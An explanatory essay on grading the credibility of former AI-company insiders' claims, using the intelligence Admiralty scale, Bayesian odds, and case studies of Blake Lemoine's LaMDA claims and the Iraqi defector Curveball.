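# How Outsiders Should Weigh Testimony from Former AI Lab Insiders

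## What former insiders report and how intelligence services grade it

A former insider is a person who worked at an AI company or sat on its board and has since resigned or lost the position. Several have made public claims about how carefully their companies test new models, what unreleased systems can do, how the leadership behaves and what the next few years will bring. Outsiders mostly cannot check these claims directly, because the companies choose which models to release, which test results to publish and which internal disputes to keep private. Current employees risk dismissal if they talk without permission, so former insiders are often the only witnesses willing to speak.

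Former insiders' testimony is hard to assess. Some insiders leave in anger or to join a competitor. Some sign an exit agreement that may forbid them to criticise the company or disclose its affairs, so even their silence is hard to interpret. Intelligence services have had a similar problem with defectors from closed governments, whose reasons for leaving may colour everything they say. The services grade the person and the report separately, because a report can be true or false whether or not the person passing it on is trustworthy.

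### Five kinds of claim

An interview with a former insider usually contains different kinds of claims. Suppose an engineer resigns and tells a journalist that she watched her manager cancel a safety test. This is an observation, so its reliability depends on her honesty, attention and memory. She then hands over the email in which the manager cancelled the test. The email is a document, and once someone has established that it is genuine and complete, her character hardly matters to its value as evidence. She adds that, according to a colleague, the chief executive gave the order. This is hearsay, a claim she learned from someone else, so the colleague's honesty and memory matter as much as her own.

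She also concludes that the company cares more about launch dates than about safety. That is an interpretation, and a listener with the same facts may interpret them differently. Finally, she predicts that one of the company's models will cause a disaster within two years. Nobody can confirm that forecast yet, but outsiders can examine her reasons now and check the outcome when the two years are up.

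Separating the claims matters because readers tend to accept or reject all five when a newspaper article attributes them to one person. A genuine email is strong evidence that the manager cancelled the test but very weak evidence of a coming disaster.

### The Admiralty scale

The standard tool for grading reports is the Admiralty scale, or Admiralty code, which dates from 1939. According to Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, which relies on Donald McLachlan's 1968 history *Room 39*, the British Director of Naval Intelligence needed a quick way to mark the many reports from ships, agents and allied services without attaching a long caveat to each. NATO later adopted and standardised the scale, and its current form is in the doctrine publication AJP-2.1, under the standardisation agreement STANAG 2511. The American version is in an appendix to the U.S. Army's *FM 2-22.3*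 (2006), a field manual on collecting intelligence from people.

An analyst gives each report a two-part grade, such as B2, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The tables pair NATO's labels with a condensed form of the Army's criteria.

| Letter | Source reliability | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; past reports have always held up |
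| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt on one of those points; most past reports were valid |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt on one of those points; some past reports were valid |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; some past reports were valid |
| E | Unreliable | No authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of invalid reports |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

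| Number | Information credibility | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; logical; fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; logical; fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; reasonably logical; fits some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed; possible but not logical; no other information exists |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; not logical; other information contradicts it |
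| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

Although F and 6 come last on their scales, they mean that the analyst cannot yet judge the source or the information. The worst grades are E and 5. The Army requires analysts to rate a source F if it has no reporting history, but notes that such a source is not necessarily untrustworthy. A 6 generally means that the information is completely new. An F6 report may therefore be both true and important.

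The letter, which grades the source, and the number, which grades the information, are meant to be independent. An A5 report comes from an excellent source but is probably wrong, while an E1 report comes from a bad source but others have confirmed it. Pangea Research warns against letting the letter influence the number, because one trusted source can then lend weight to claims that nobody has examined.

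The Army's version of the scale fits AI companies badly because it bases a source's letter grade entirely on previous reporting. Most former insiders have never reported anything publicly, so on a strict reading nearly all of them get an F, and an engineer who ran a test gets the same grade as a receptionist who heard about it. Pangea Research makes a similar complaint about social media, where an established account and one opened that morning both get an F. It seems better to base the grade on a person's access and competence as well as their record, and to keep F for people about whom outsiders know too little on all three.

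The numbers have a different weakness. Rating a report 2 or 3 requires other information to compare it with, and outsiders often have none about what happens inside a private company. The accurate rating for a claim about an unreleased model will often be 6, however plausible the claim sounds.

### Four questions about a source

A letter grade is only as good as the reasons for it. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything* (2016) distinguishes a witness's statement that an event occurred from the event itself, since the statement would prove the event only if the witness were perfectly credible. Four questions cover most of the ways a statement can fail to match the event.

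The first thing to assess is access, meaning what the person could see, hear or read at first hand. A member of a safety team may know one evaluation in great detail and nothing about the board's discussions. Access also ends when the person leaves, so whatever they report about later events at the company is hearsay or inference.

Competence is a separate matter, because a person can witness something and misunderstand it. David Schum of George Mason University and Jon Morris of the CIA put competence first in their scheme for assessing human sources, in a 2007 article in *Law, Probability and Risk*. They then divided the witness's credibility into three parts, which Sources and Methods (2008), a blog on intelligence analysis, presents as questions. Veracity is whether the source believes what they are saying. Objectivity is whether that belief came from the evidence the source obtained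 rather than from what they expected or hoped. Observational sensitivity, or accuracy of observation, is how good that evidence was.

The scheme is useful because a sincere witness can still fail on objectivity, by seeing what they expected to see, or on observation, by having had a poor view. Public argument about a whistleblower tends to consider only veracity, so listeners believe the person once they decide the person isn't lying.

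Judging objectivity also means asking about motive, for which the Admiralty scale has no field, as Pangea Research points out. Motivated reporting bends towards what the source stands to gain, or towards what the source or the listener already believes. The listener's part is easy to forget. A journalist who already distrusts a company will readily believe a story against it, and an investor who would rather hear that all is well will readily believe that. Motive can also make a claim more credible, since few people would make up a claim that loses them money, friends or reputation.

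The last question is how the claim was passed on. British police forces grade this directly under the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* guidance. An officer marks information A if the source knows it first-hand, B if the source knows it indirectly but separate first-hand information supports it, C if the source only heard it from someone else, D if it cannot be assessed and E if there is reason to think it false. These letters mean something different from the Admiralty letters, so the two systems should not be mixed.

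Testimony loses information each time someone passes it on. *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's critique of intelligence methods, treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives each step. If one person passes on information with a reliability of 0.5 and a second relays it with a reliability of 0.9, the result has a reliability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, because the second person cannot restore what the first one lost.

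### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, announced that one of the company's chatbots had become sentient. The chatbot was built on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a system for open-ended conversation. Google's Responsible AI group was testing LaMDA chatbots for hate speech and other toxic output, and this work persuaded Lemoine that the model was self-aware, according to DeepLearning.AI's *LaMDA Comes Alive?* Google placed him on leave in early June. According to Gorr's *AI & Human Interaction*, the *Washington Post* ran the story on 11 June. Google had dismissed him by the end of July.

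Lemoine's evidence was *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), a document he and a collaborator had written for colleagues. Most of it is an edited interview with the chatbot, and it includes an unusually careful note on method. The interview combines four conversations Lemoine held on 28 March 2022 with five his collaborator held on 30 March. They shortened the text, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own prompts, marking each reworded prompt as edited, but kept LaMDA's replies verbatim, although they sometimes joined several into one. They linked the full text of every conversation, listed the hours in which the exchanges would appear in Google's logs, and permitted colleagues with access to the logs to check them. They also admitted that the chat interface hid which model was answering.

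The claim that LaMDA produced these replies is an observation supported by a document. Lemoine had direct access, needed no special expertise to copy text, and risked being contradicted by anyone with the logs. B2 is a fair grade because the source had good access and the claim, though unconfirmed, was consistent with how such systems behave. Only a comparison with Google's logs could raise the 2 to a 1.

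The conclusion that LaMDA was sentient is an interpretation, and the same document contains most of the reasons to doubt it. Near the start, Lemoine told the chatbot he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. He later explained to it that the conversation was meant to convince engineers that it was a person. Prompts like these invite agreement. LaMDA's output also included statements about itself that could not be literally true, such as that it enjoyed time with friends and family, and Lemoine remarked during the interview that it had often described experiences, like being in a classroom, that he knew it had not had. A reader who discounts these statements has little reason to accept its claim to have a soul. Lemoine also conceded in the conversation that nobody knew how to find feelings among the network's billions of numerical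 weights. ZDNet's *Sentient?* reviewed the roughly 5,000-word transcript and found what felt like a typical chatbot.

Lemoine's veracity was hardly in question, since he plainly believed what he was saying. His testimony failed on objectivity and observation, because a transcript is excellent evidence of which words a system produced but poor evidence of whether it felt anything. The sentience claim earns F4, with an F because nobody has a record of judging machine sentience correctly and a 4 because the conclusion was possible but did not follow from the evidence. There is still no agreed test that would change the grade. The written document was more cautious than the headlines. Its introduction says the question had no definitive answer yet and calls only for people to take it seriously.

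Lemoine's claim about bias received much less attention than his claim about sentience. In July, he told *Business Insider* that the chatbot held discriminatory views about some races and religions, and he blamed a lack of diversity among its engineers (Fortune, 2022). His group's job was to find toxic output, so the claim about bias deserves B2. His explanation of the cause is an interpretation and deserves perhaps C3. A person's letter can reasonably change with the subject, so readers who had dismissed him over sentience had no good reason to ignore him on bias, where his access and competence were both much stronger.

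### How far a report should move a belief

The Admiralty scale gives each report a two-part grade but no rule for how the report should change a reader's mind. Tucker's main objection is that the scale never combines the two values, so it can't rank a B3 report against a C2. This problem is separate from the errors that experimenters have found among analysts who grade reports. Tucker proposes Bayes' theorem as the remedy. Bayesian reasoning has a long history in law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, Finkelstein and Fairley gave one of the first systematic accounts of its use with trial evidence in 1970.

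The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

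Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company skipped a safety test, which is prior odds of 1 to 4. A former insider then reports that the company skipped it. If someone in this person's position would report a skipped test 80% of the time when it had happened, and would make the same accusation 10% of the time when it had not, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 10 = 8. The posterior odds are 1/4 × 8, or 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%. A second, independent source of the same quality multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 16 to 1, which is 94%.

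The figures are invented, but varying them shows where the four questions enter the calculation. Every row below starts from 20%.

| Source | Reports it if true | Reports it if false | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original witness | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Witness with a strong reason to accuse | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Witness whose interests the claim damages | 80% | 2% | 40 | 91% |
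| Intermediary who relays the original witness | 73% | 13.5% | 5.4 | 57% |

The row for the intermediary assumes that this person passes on the witness's report 90% of the time and, when the witness has reported nothing, tells the same story 5% of the time. The witness with a strong reason to accuse is no less likely to speak up when the claim is true, so the motive weakens the testimony only through the column for false claims. That column deserves most of the attention but usually gets the least, because people ask how likely an insider would be to know about such a thing and forget to ask how likely this insider would be to allege it even if it were false.

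For Lemoine's transcript, the ratio is close to 1. A system trained on vast amounts of human conversation would very probably answer questions about its feelings in the language of feelings, whether or not it had any. If the words were about equally likely either way, reading them should barely change a person's opinion.

The same arithmetic applies to silence. If the original witness would report a skipped test 80% of the time, then a witness who leaves and reports nothing is evidence that the test took place, and the 20% probability that it was skipped falls to about 5%. An exit agreement can remove almost all of this reassurance. If the contract cuts the chance of speaking to 10% when the claim is true and 1% when it is false, silence lowers the 20% only to about 19%.

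A claim's prior probability deserves as much scrutiny as its source. Tucker points out that a detailed story is less probable beforehand than a vague one, because more particulars have to be true at once, yet detail makes a lone witness more persuasive. He partly blames this effect for the trust that American and German services placed in Curveball, an Iraqi defector who gave an elaborate account of mobile weapons laboratories.

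### Independent and circular reports

The probability rises from 67% to 94% only if the second source is independent, meaning that its information does not trace back to the first. Someone who merely repeats the original witness would do so whether the story was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67%, however many people repeat it. Circular reporting is the error of counting such repetitions as separate sources. The College of Policing tells officers explicitly that information seeming to corroborate a report must not come from the same original source.

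Agreement between independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each witness is unreliable. In Tucker's example, two people each guess a seven-digit number, and neither has any confidence in the answer. If both give the same number, and no familiar number or private contact explains the match, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, since seven people answering at random will all say yes a little under 1% of the time. For claims about AI companies, it follows that two former employees who independently give the same date, meeting and decision provide much stronger evidence than ten who agree that the culture was bad.

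Sources who have had no contact with each other can also agree because they share an interest. Tucker notes that before Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, the Mossad relied on Maronite Christian sources who promised that the population would welcome Israeli troops as liberators. The losing side in a civil war wants foreign help and will tend to give such assurances whether or not they are true. Former employees who share a grievance or a view of AI risk could also give matching accounts, even if they are all honest.

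Tucker argues, though, that one witness's testimony can prompt another's without destroying their independence. Investigators sometimes tell reluctant witnesses that one of them has already talked, without revealing what was said, and the others then come forward. Their accounts remain independent because no information about the events passed between them. By this standard, a wave of resignations in which each departure encourages the next can still yield independent evidence. The harder problem is probably that members of one team have discussed the events among themselves long before any of them speaks in public.

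The coverage of Lemoine illustrates circular reporting on a small scale. The day after the *Post* story, Prater (2022) reported the news in *Fortune*, in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, and many other outlets did the same. A reader who saw ten headlines was still relying on one engineer and one set of transcripts. Details also changed between reports. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* gave Lemoine's hiring of a lawyer for LaMDA as part of the reason for his leave. Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, then reported Lemoine's own version, in which LaMDA asked for an attorney and did the hiring itself, and he only introduced them.

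### Grading the cases

The same procedure applies to each case, whether the witness is a Soviet defector or a former director of an AI company. The first step is to split the account into separate claims, each of one kind: observation, document, hearsay, interpretation or forecast. The next is to give every important claim a two-part grade based on the evidence outsiders had when the person spoke, and a second grade based on later evidence.

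Both grades are necessary because the letter rates the source and the number rates the claim. A claim that deserved a 3 when the source made it may later prove false, but the people who gave it a 3 were still right to do so. Later evidence will mostly change the number. The letter should change only when something new comes to light about the source's record, access or competence. Some philosophers would also rate a source as more reliable because other sources agree with it. Tucker rejects this as a fallacy and notes that hostile services exploit it by planting several false reports that support one another.

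The grades are this report's own judgements, not an intelligence service's. A careful reader could often defend a grade one step higher or lower.

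## Tests of the grading scale and of the accuracy of people who leave

In the late 1960s the US Army was building computers to process battlefield reports, and its researchers began to test whether the grades on those reports were meaningful. The Admiralty scale assumes that raters judge the source and the information separately, and that the person who reads "C3" understands roughly what the person who wrote it meant. The tests gave little support to either assumption.

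### Whether raters keep the letter and the number apart

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises the earliest field evidence, a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of the short reports that soldiers sent during an exercise with an early command computer. Fewer than half of the reports had both ratings. Of those that did, 87% had one of the six matching grades (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74% had B2.

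A matching grade isn't necessarily a mistake. Good sources tend to send true reports, and Samet points out that when nothing else is known about a report, the source's record is the best estimate of whether it is true. But if the rater copied the number from the letter, the reader sees two favourable ratings and may not realise that they reflect a single piece of evidence. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) found signs that raters use the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility, and not the reverse.

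In a follow-up, Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course grade reports that the school had already graded. The officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on the letter and nearly half the time on the number. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the correct grade, made no difference. The number is harder to get right even for trained people who have other reports to compare, which is discouraging for outsiders who have almost nothing to compare with a former insider's claim.

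### How officers read the grades

Samet studied the readers, using 37 Army captains about to finish the career course for military intelligence officers. About 60 officers attended each of two sessions held two weeks apart. Of the 49 who attended both, he excluded 12 because some of their answers were incoherent. Of the 37 who remained, 21 had used the scale before, typically for about a year. On a quiz about the wording of the categories, the experienced officers scored 71% and the others 55%.

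In one task, the officers imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps. They had one report naming each camp, and the reports differed only in their grades. In all 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, for example A3 against C1. The officers favored the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one officer favored the better letter most of the time in both sessions.

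In another task, they saw one half of a grade and judged how likely each possible value of the other half was. Ten of the 37 answered as the field manual required, treating the letter as no guide to the number. The other 27 expected the halves to match. Given a C, they thought a 3 was most likely and numbers further from 3 were less likely. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the source and the information independently.

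Samet also gave participants a report that their camp would be attacked the next day, graded with only a letter or only a number, and asked how likely the attack was. The average estimates followed the order of the grades.

| Letter alone | Mean probability | Number alone | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.57 | 3 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.36 | 4 | 0.38 |
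| E | 0.18 | 5 | 0.21 |

The officers' answers varied widely around the averages. Their readings of "fairly reliable" ranged from a 40% to an 80% chance that the report was true, and "possibly true" had the same range. Even "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 70% to 100%. In odds, 40% is 2 to 3 and 80% is 4 to 1, a sixfold difference. Two people can therefore accept the same grade and still disagree by almost as much as a fairly good witness would move either of them, which was a factor of 8 in the invented example of the skipped safety test.

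The officers did agree closely on the order of the ratings. When they rated all 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation between any two officers' rankings was 0.89. So a reader can probably assume that a B2 is better than a C3, but can't tell how much better. The number again affected the officers' estimates more than the letter did. Moving one step down the number scale lowered the average probability by about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the letter scale. An A5 report averaged 0.38, while an E1 report, from a source with no credibility, averaged about twice that.

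### Later experiments with analysts and the public

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, studied the question again with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades, including mismatched ones such as A5 and E1. For each grade, they used sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

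In Kelly's study, the number mostly stopped dominating. Analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5, as Samet's officers would have, but had no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The public showed no preference in any of the three comparisons. A plausible reason for the difference is that Samet's officers were thinking about an actual event, an attack on a camp, while Kelly's participants were rating grades with no content attached.

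The wording of the question mattered more. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts gave more weight to the letter in all three comparisons and the public did in two, although the question was about the information and not the person. This matters to anyone reading an interview with a former insider, because asking whether a claim is trustworthy leads people to judge the speaker, while asking how likely it is to be accurate seems to produce a more balanced judgment. Accuracy ratings were also the only ones that consistently predicted whether people would use the information.

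Kelly and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier result of their own. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) had found that analysts who were asked the same thing twice answered more consistently when a grade's letter and number agreed. But the formula they used to measure error tends to give lower values for answers near the ends of the scale, where grades like A1 and E5 fall. With a different formula, answers were most consistent for moderately mismatched grades such as A3, both in the new data and in the 2023 data. Two further comparisons that controlled for how extreme the answers were gave mixed results, so it remains unclear whether mismatched grades confuse people.

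The analysts and the public behaved alike on most measures, although 62% of the analysts and only 13% of the public said they knew the scales. Knowing the scales apparently makes little difference. The paper cautions that most analysts don't specialize in grading reports, and that people who grade them every day might perform better.

### The problem with "confirmed"

A grade of 1 is supposed to be the best a claim can get, but Samet asked whether several sources confirming one another's reports of something highly improbable is better than an unconfirmed report of something quite likely.

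A claim can still be more likely false than true after two independent sources confirm it. Suppose a claim has a 1% prior chance of being true, and two independent sources report it, each with a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99, which is a probability of 39%. If the second source merely repeated the first, the probability is about 7%.

The scale's wording has not always made clear that confirming sources should be independent. The label in Samet's day was "confirmed by other sources", and NATO's 2003 standard, as Kelly and colleagues quote it, required only that the information come from a different source than the existing information. The Army's 2006 manual requires independent sources, but the scale includes no procedure for checking whether two people learned the information separately.

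### Proposed reforms and the police scale

Samet proposed replacing the two ratings with one number for each report, the probability that it is true, based on everything known about the source, the situation and other reports. He would still have kept a running record of each source's accuracy, divided by subject if needed. His officers favoured a single scale by 21 to 16. NATO analysts had argued in 1970 that numbers would also translate between languages better than phrases like "fairly reliable". The main difficulty, which Samet recognised, is that the probabilities have to be accurate. About 70% of the reports rated 70% should turn out to be true, and nobody knew whether raters could achieve that.

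Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argued that existing methods hide the rater's subjective judgement instead of guiding it, and proposed a list of questions for analysts. They also contributed to a report by the NATO research group SAS-114 on how intelligence services assess and communicate uncertainty. Icard (2023) instead proposed a grid of nine cells, each described in words, that classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false.

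A single probability has a serious drawback for outsiders judging an AI company, because it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on any one source. If a reader gives a claim a 70% probability and learns months later that a former engineer exaggerated her role, the reader can't tell how far to lower it. The sensible compromise is to keep the letter and number grades, write down the reason for each, and add a rough probability for any claim that matters. The written reasons also guard against giving a B2 without much thought. Both of Blake Lemoine's better-supported claims received that grade, and without the reasons it would be hard to tell whether anyone had thought about them.

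British police forces used to grade reports on a 5x5x5 system, with five grades for the source, five for the information and five handling codes. The College of Policing now prescribes 3x5x2, which cuts the source grades to three and the handling codes to two. Its guidance does not explain the reduction, but the Army experiments suggest a good reason for it, since raters who put three quarters of all reports in one category were not using the fine distinctions. Samet would have disagreed, because he cited research showing that people convey more information with nine categories than with five.

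Under the new scale a source is reliable, untested or not reliable. "Reliable" requires both competence and a record of accurate information. An officer who chooses "not reliable" has to state the grounds, and the College of Policing's list of grounds includes motive, which the Admiralty scale leaves out. The police information grade depends mostly on whether the source knows something first-hand, so it is more independent of the source grade than NATO's information grade is, since even a habitual liar can be an eyewitness.

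Nearly every former AI insider would be "untested" on this scale. Its users are meant to treat information from an untested source with caution and consider looking for corroboration before acting on it. That seems about right, and it is more useful than an Admiralty F.

### How often people who complain are right

A grade applies to one source and one claim. To turn it into a probability, a reader also needs starting odds, which can come from the record of other people who have accused their employers.

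The largest collection of such records belongs to NAVEX, which sells whistleblowing hotlines and software for handling reports, and publishes a yearly benchmark from its customers' data. In recent editions, the typical customer substantiated somewhat more than 40% of the reports it investigated, and named reports were substantiated more often than anonymous ones. NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines produce useful information, but its customers have a reason to find reports unsubstantiated, because they are judging accusations against themselves. An unsubstantiated report may also be true if the investigator couldn't find enough evidence.

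The advantage of named reports has at least two possible explanations. Investigators can go back to a named person with questions, and people may be more careful about what they allege when their name is on it. Greater care would be a reason to trust former insiders who speak publicly. The chance to ask questions would only suggest that their claims are easier to check, provided that someone with access tries.

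A substantiation rate is easy to misuse in Bayes' theorem. It is the share of accusations that proved true, so it already accounts for the accusation having been made. Multiplying the corresponding odds by the likelihood ratio for the same accusation would count it twice. Outsiders should instead start from the rate and adjust for how this accusation differs from an ordinary one. Suppose the rate is 45%, which is odds of about 0.8 to 1, and the former insider has supplied internal documents of a kind that is three times as common with true accusations as with false ones. The odds become roughly 2.5 to 1, or 71%.

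### Who exposes fraud, and whether money spoils the evidence

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), the federal stock market regulator. In 82% of the cases where the researchers could name the employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties changed.

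The study covered only frauds that had surfaced, so it can't be used to estimate how often employees' accusations are false. It does give some evidence of how often employees who know about misconduct stay silent. Some employees at most of these companies must have known about the fraud, yet in 83% of cases somebody else exposed it. If the chance that an employee will reveal real misconduct is closer to 17% than to the 80% assumed earlier for the skipped safety test, then hearing nothing lowers a 20% suspicion only to about 17%, even when no exit agreement discourages employees from speaking.

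Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered, commonly between 15% and 30%. In health care, where the law often applies because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

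Rewards could attract weak claims. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). American appeals courts had interpreted the Act differently, which made suing more attractive in some places than in others, and people filed more lawsuits where the incentives were stronger. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits in those places, and a larger share ended in settlements. Both shares should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had been weak.

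This is good evidence against dismissing witnesses simply because they stand to gain, but the result depends on how the reward works. A whistleblower under the Act receives nothing if the claim fails, and government lawyers investigate before anyone is paid. Interviews, book deals and jobs with rival companies don't come with these safeguards. Testimony from accusers who benefit whether or not their claims are true should still get the lower likelihood ratio used for witnesses with a strong reason to accuse.

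### Former members of religious communities

The other worry about people who leave is that leaving distorts their memory. Sociologists of religion argued about this for years, because so much of what outsiders knew about closed religious groups came from people who had quit them. Bryan Wilson of Oxford, one of the strongest sceptics, thought former members needed to justify both joining and leaving, so they tended to recast their past as a story of deception and rehearse it until it became fixed. He did not regard their testimony as reliable evidence for a scholar or a court.

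Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who had studied communes for years, compared the accounts of people who had left religious communities with those of people who had stayed. His 1996 paper, *Reliability and Validity of Apostate Accounts in the Study of Religious Communities*, found the leavers' accounts to be about as reliable.

Even if Wilson is right about the motive, his conclusion may not follow, because people who stay also have a reason to shape the story, since they have to justify staying. The relevant comparison is between the two groups, but outsiders who discount a former employee's testimony for bitterness rarely do the same for current employees, who have salaries and shares to protect. Zablocki's result does not show that either group is accurate. It also concerned ordinary members of the communities he studied, and people who seek out journalists may differ from them.

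### What carries over to AI companies

This evidence is most useful for claims that resemble a workplace complaint, such as an allegation that a manager cancelled a test or misinformed the board. These claims concern past events that somebody with access could investigate. A starting probability of roughly 40% to 50% is defensible for them, before considering the documents, the source's access and anything the company has admitted. The figure is loose because NAVEX's reports come from all kinds of workplace, and about half of them concern personnel matters such as harassment or unfair treatment.

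It is much harder to measure how often claims that a company is reckless are accurate. Skipping a voluntary safety evaluation may be legal, so there may be no court or regulator to rule on it. The whistleblower studies could estimate accuracy because settlements and government decisions marked some claims as sound. When no institution judges a claim, the lack of a verdict is not evidence for or against it.

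This evidence is least useful for judging forecasts. Samet's officers also judged forecasts, but an army finds out the next day whether the enemy attacked the camp, and after a few hundred reports it can calculate how often those graded B2 come true. A former AI researcher may make only one prediction, about a date several years away. If she gives it a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have been badly wrong, or the less likely outcome may have occurred. Neither a rate of substantiated workplace complaints nor a study of how well people remember a commune has any bearing on her prediction.

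Part of a forecast can still be graded like other testimony, because a former insider may have seen how an unreleased model performed or how quickly results were improving when they left. Their access helps less with predicting a date from those observations. People who resign because they fear what is coming are also likely to be those who already had the most alarming forecasts, so agreement among several of them on a date is weaker evidence than it appears. Outsiders can better judge a forecaster by a series of short-range predictions with probabilities, which they can score as the dates pass.

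## Two Iraqi defectors: Curveball and Hussein Kamel

Iraq is a rare case in which outsiders could enter a closed institution and check defectors' accounts against what they found. After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team the United States and its allies sent to look for weapons, searched sites, read government files and questioned officials. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s and had not resumed making them.

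Two defectors had already spoken about those weapons. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, described mobile factories for germ weapons. The factories did not exist, but American intelligence agencies believed him. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He was right, but in 2002 American officials cited his defection as evidence of the danger from Iraq and omitted that statement.

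### Curveball's story and the people who heard it

According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a set of declassified documents with commentary, Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. His request led to interviews with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. He said he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq had begun to make biological weapons on trailers to hide the work from UN inspectors. He later built a model of one site and drew detailed sketches of it. He also claimed to have been present at a 1998 production accident that killed 12 workers.

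Curveball's account reached Washington third-hand. He spoke English and Arabic, the BND's officers wrote their reports in German, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated those into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from people, sent almost 100 reports from him to other agencies, according to the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005). President Bush appointed the commission to explain why the intelligence agencies had been wrong.

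The BND would not let Americans question Curveball. It said he would refuse to speak to them and told them several times that he spoke no English. Only one American, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, met him before the war. The official saw him in May 2000 to check whether he had ever been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the result was inconclusive. The official noticed that he spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover, and worried that Curveball might be an alcoholic.

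Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that the service was only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated once analysts found his information credible. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, not whether he had worked where he claimed. The Admiralty scale rates a source's reliability separately from the credibility of his information, but here the collectors did not rate Curveball's reliability and the analysts inferred it from the credibility of his reports. Vetting can itself produce errors, as when the CIA held Yuri Nosenko, a genuine Soviet defector, as a suspected plant.

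### How "could" became "has"

Before 2000, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In December 2000 the CIA wrote that credible reporting "from a single source" suggested production, but that it could not confirm this. By October 2001 its weapons analysis centre, WINPAC, judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators in September 2002 that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint judgement of all the agencies, expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

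Curveball was the main source throughout, and the agencies had gained no better access to him. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded, in findings reproduced by OnTheIssues, that the statement "Baghdad has biological weapons" overstated what the agencies knew and that the estimate did not explain the uncertainties.

The estimate's wording hid the problem. The estimate called Curveball a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but anyone outside the agencies would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. The estimate also attributed its claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources, although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each.

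Much of the analysts' confidence came from technical detail. WINPAC's lead analyst on biological weapons argued that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 gave as one reason to believe him that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design, and added "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, found no sign that anyone had built a replica or produced any agent; the contractors seem to have made only drawings.

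Even a working replica would have been weak evidence, because it would have shown only that such a trailer was possible. An engineer could sketch a workable laboratory whether or not he had ever seen one, so the likelihood ratio for a workable design is not far above 1. Details about particular people, dates and places would have been more useful, because investigators could have checked them.

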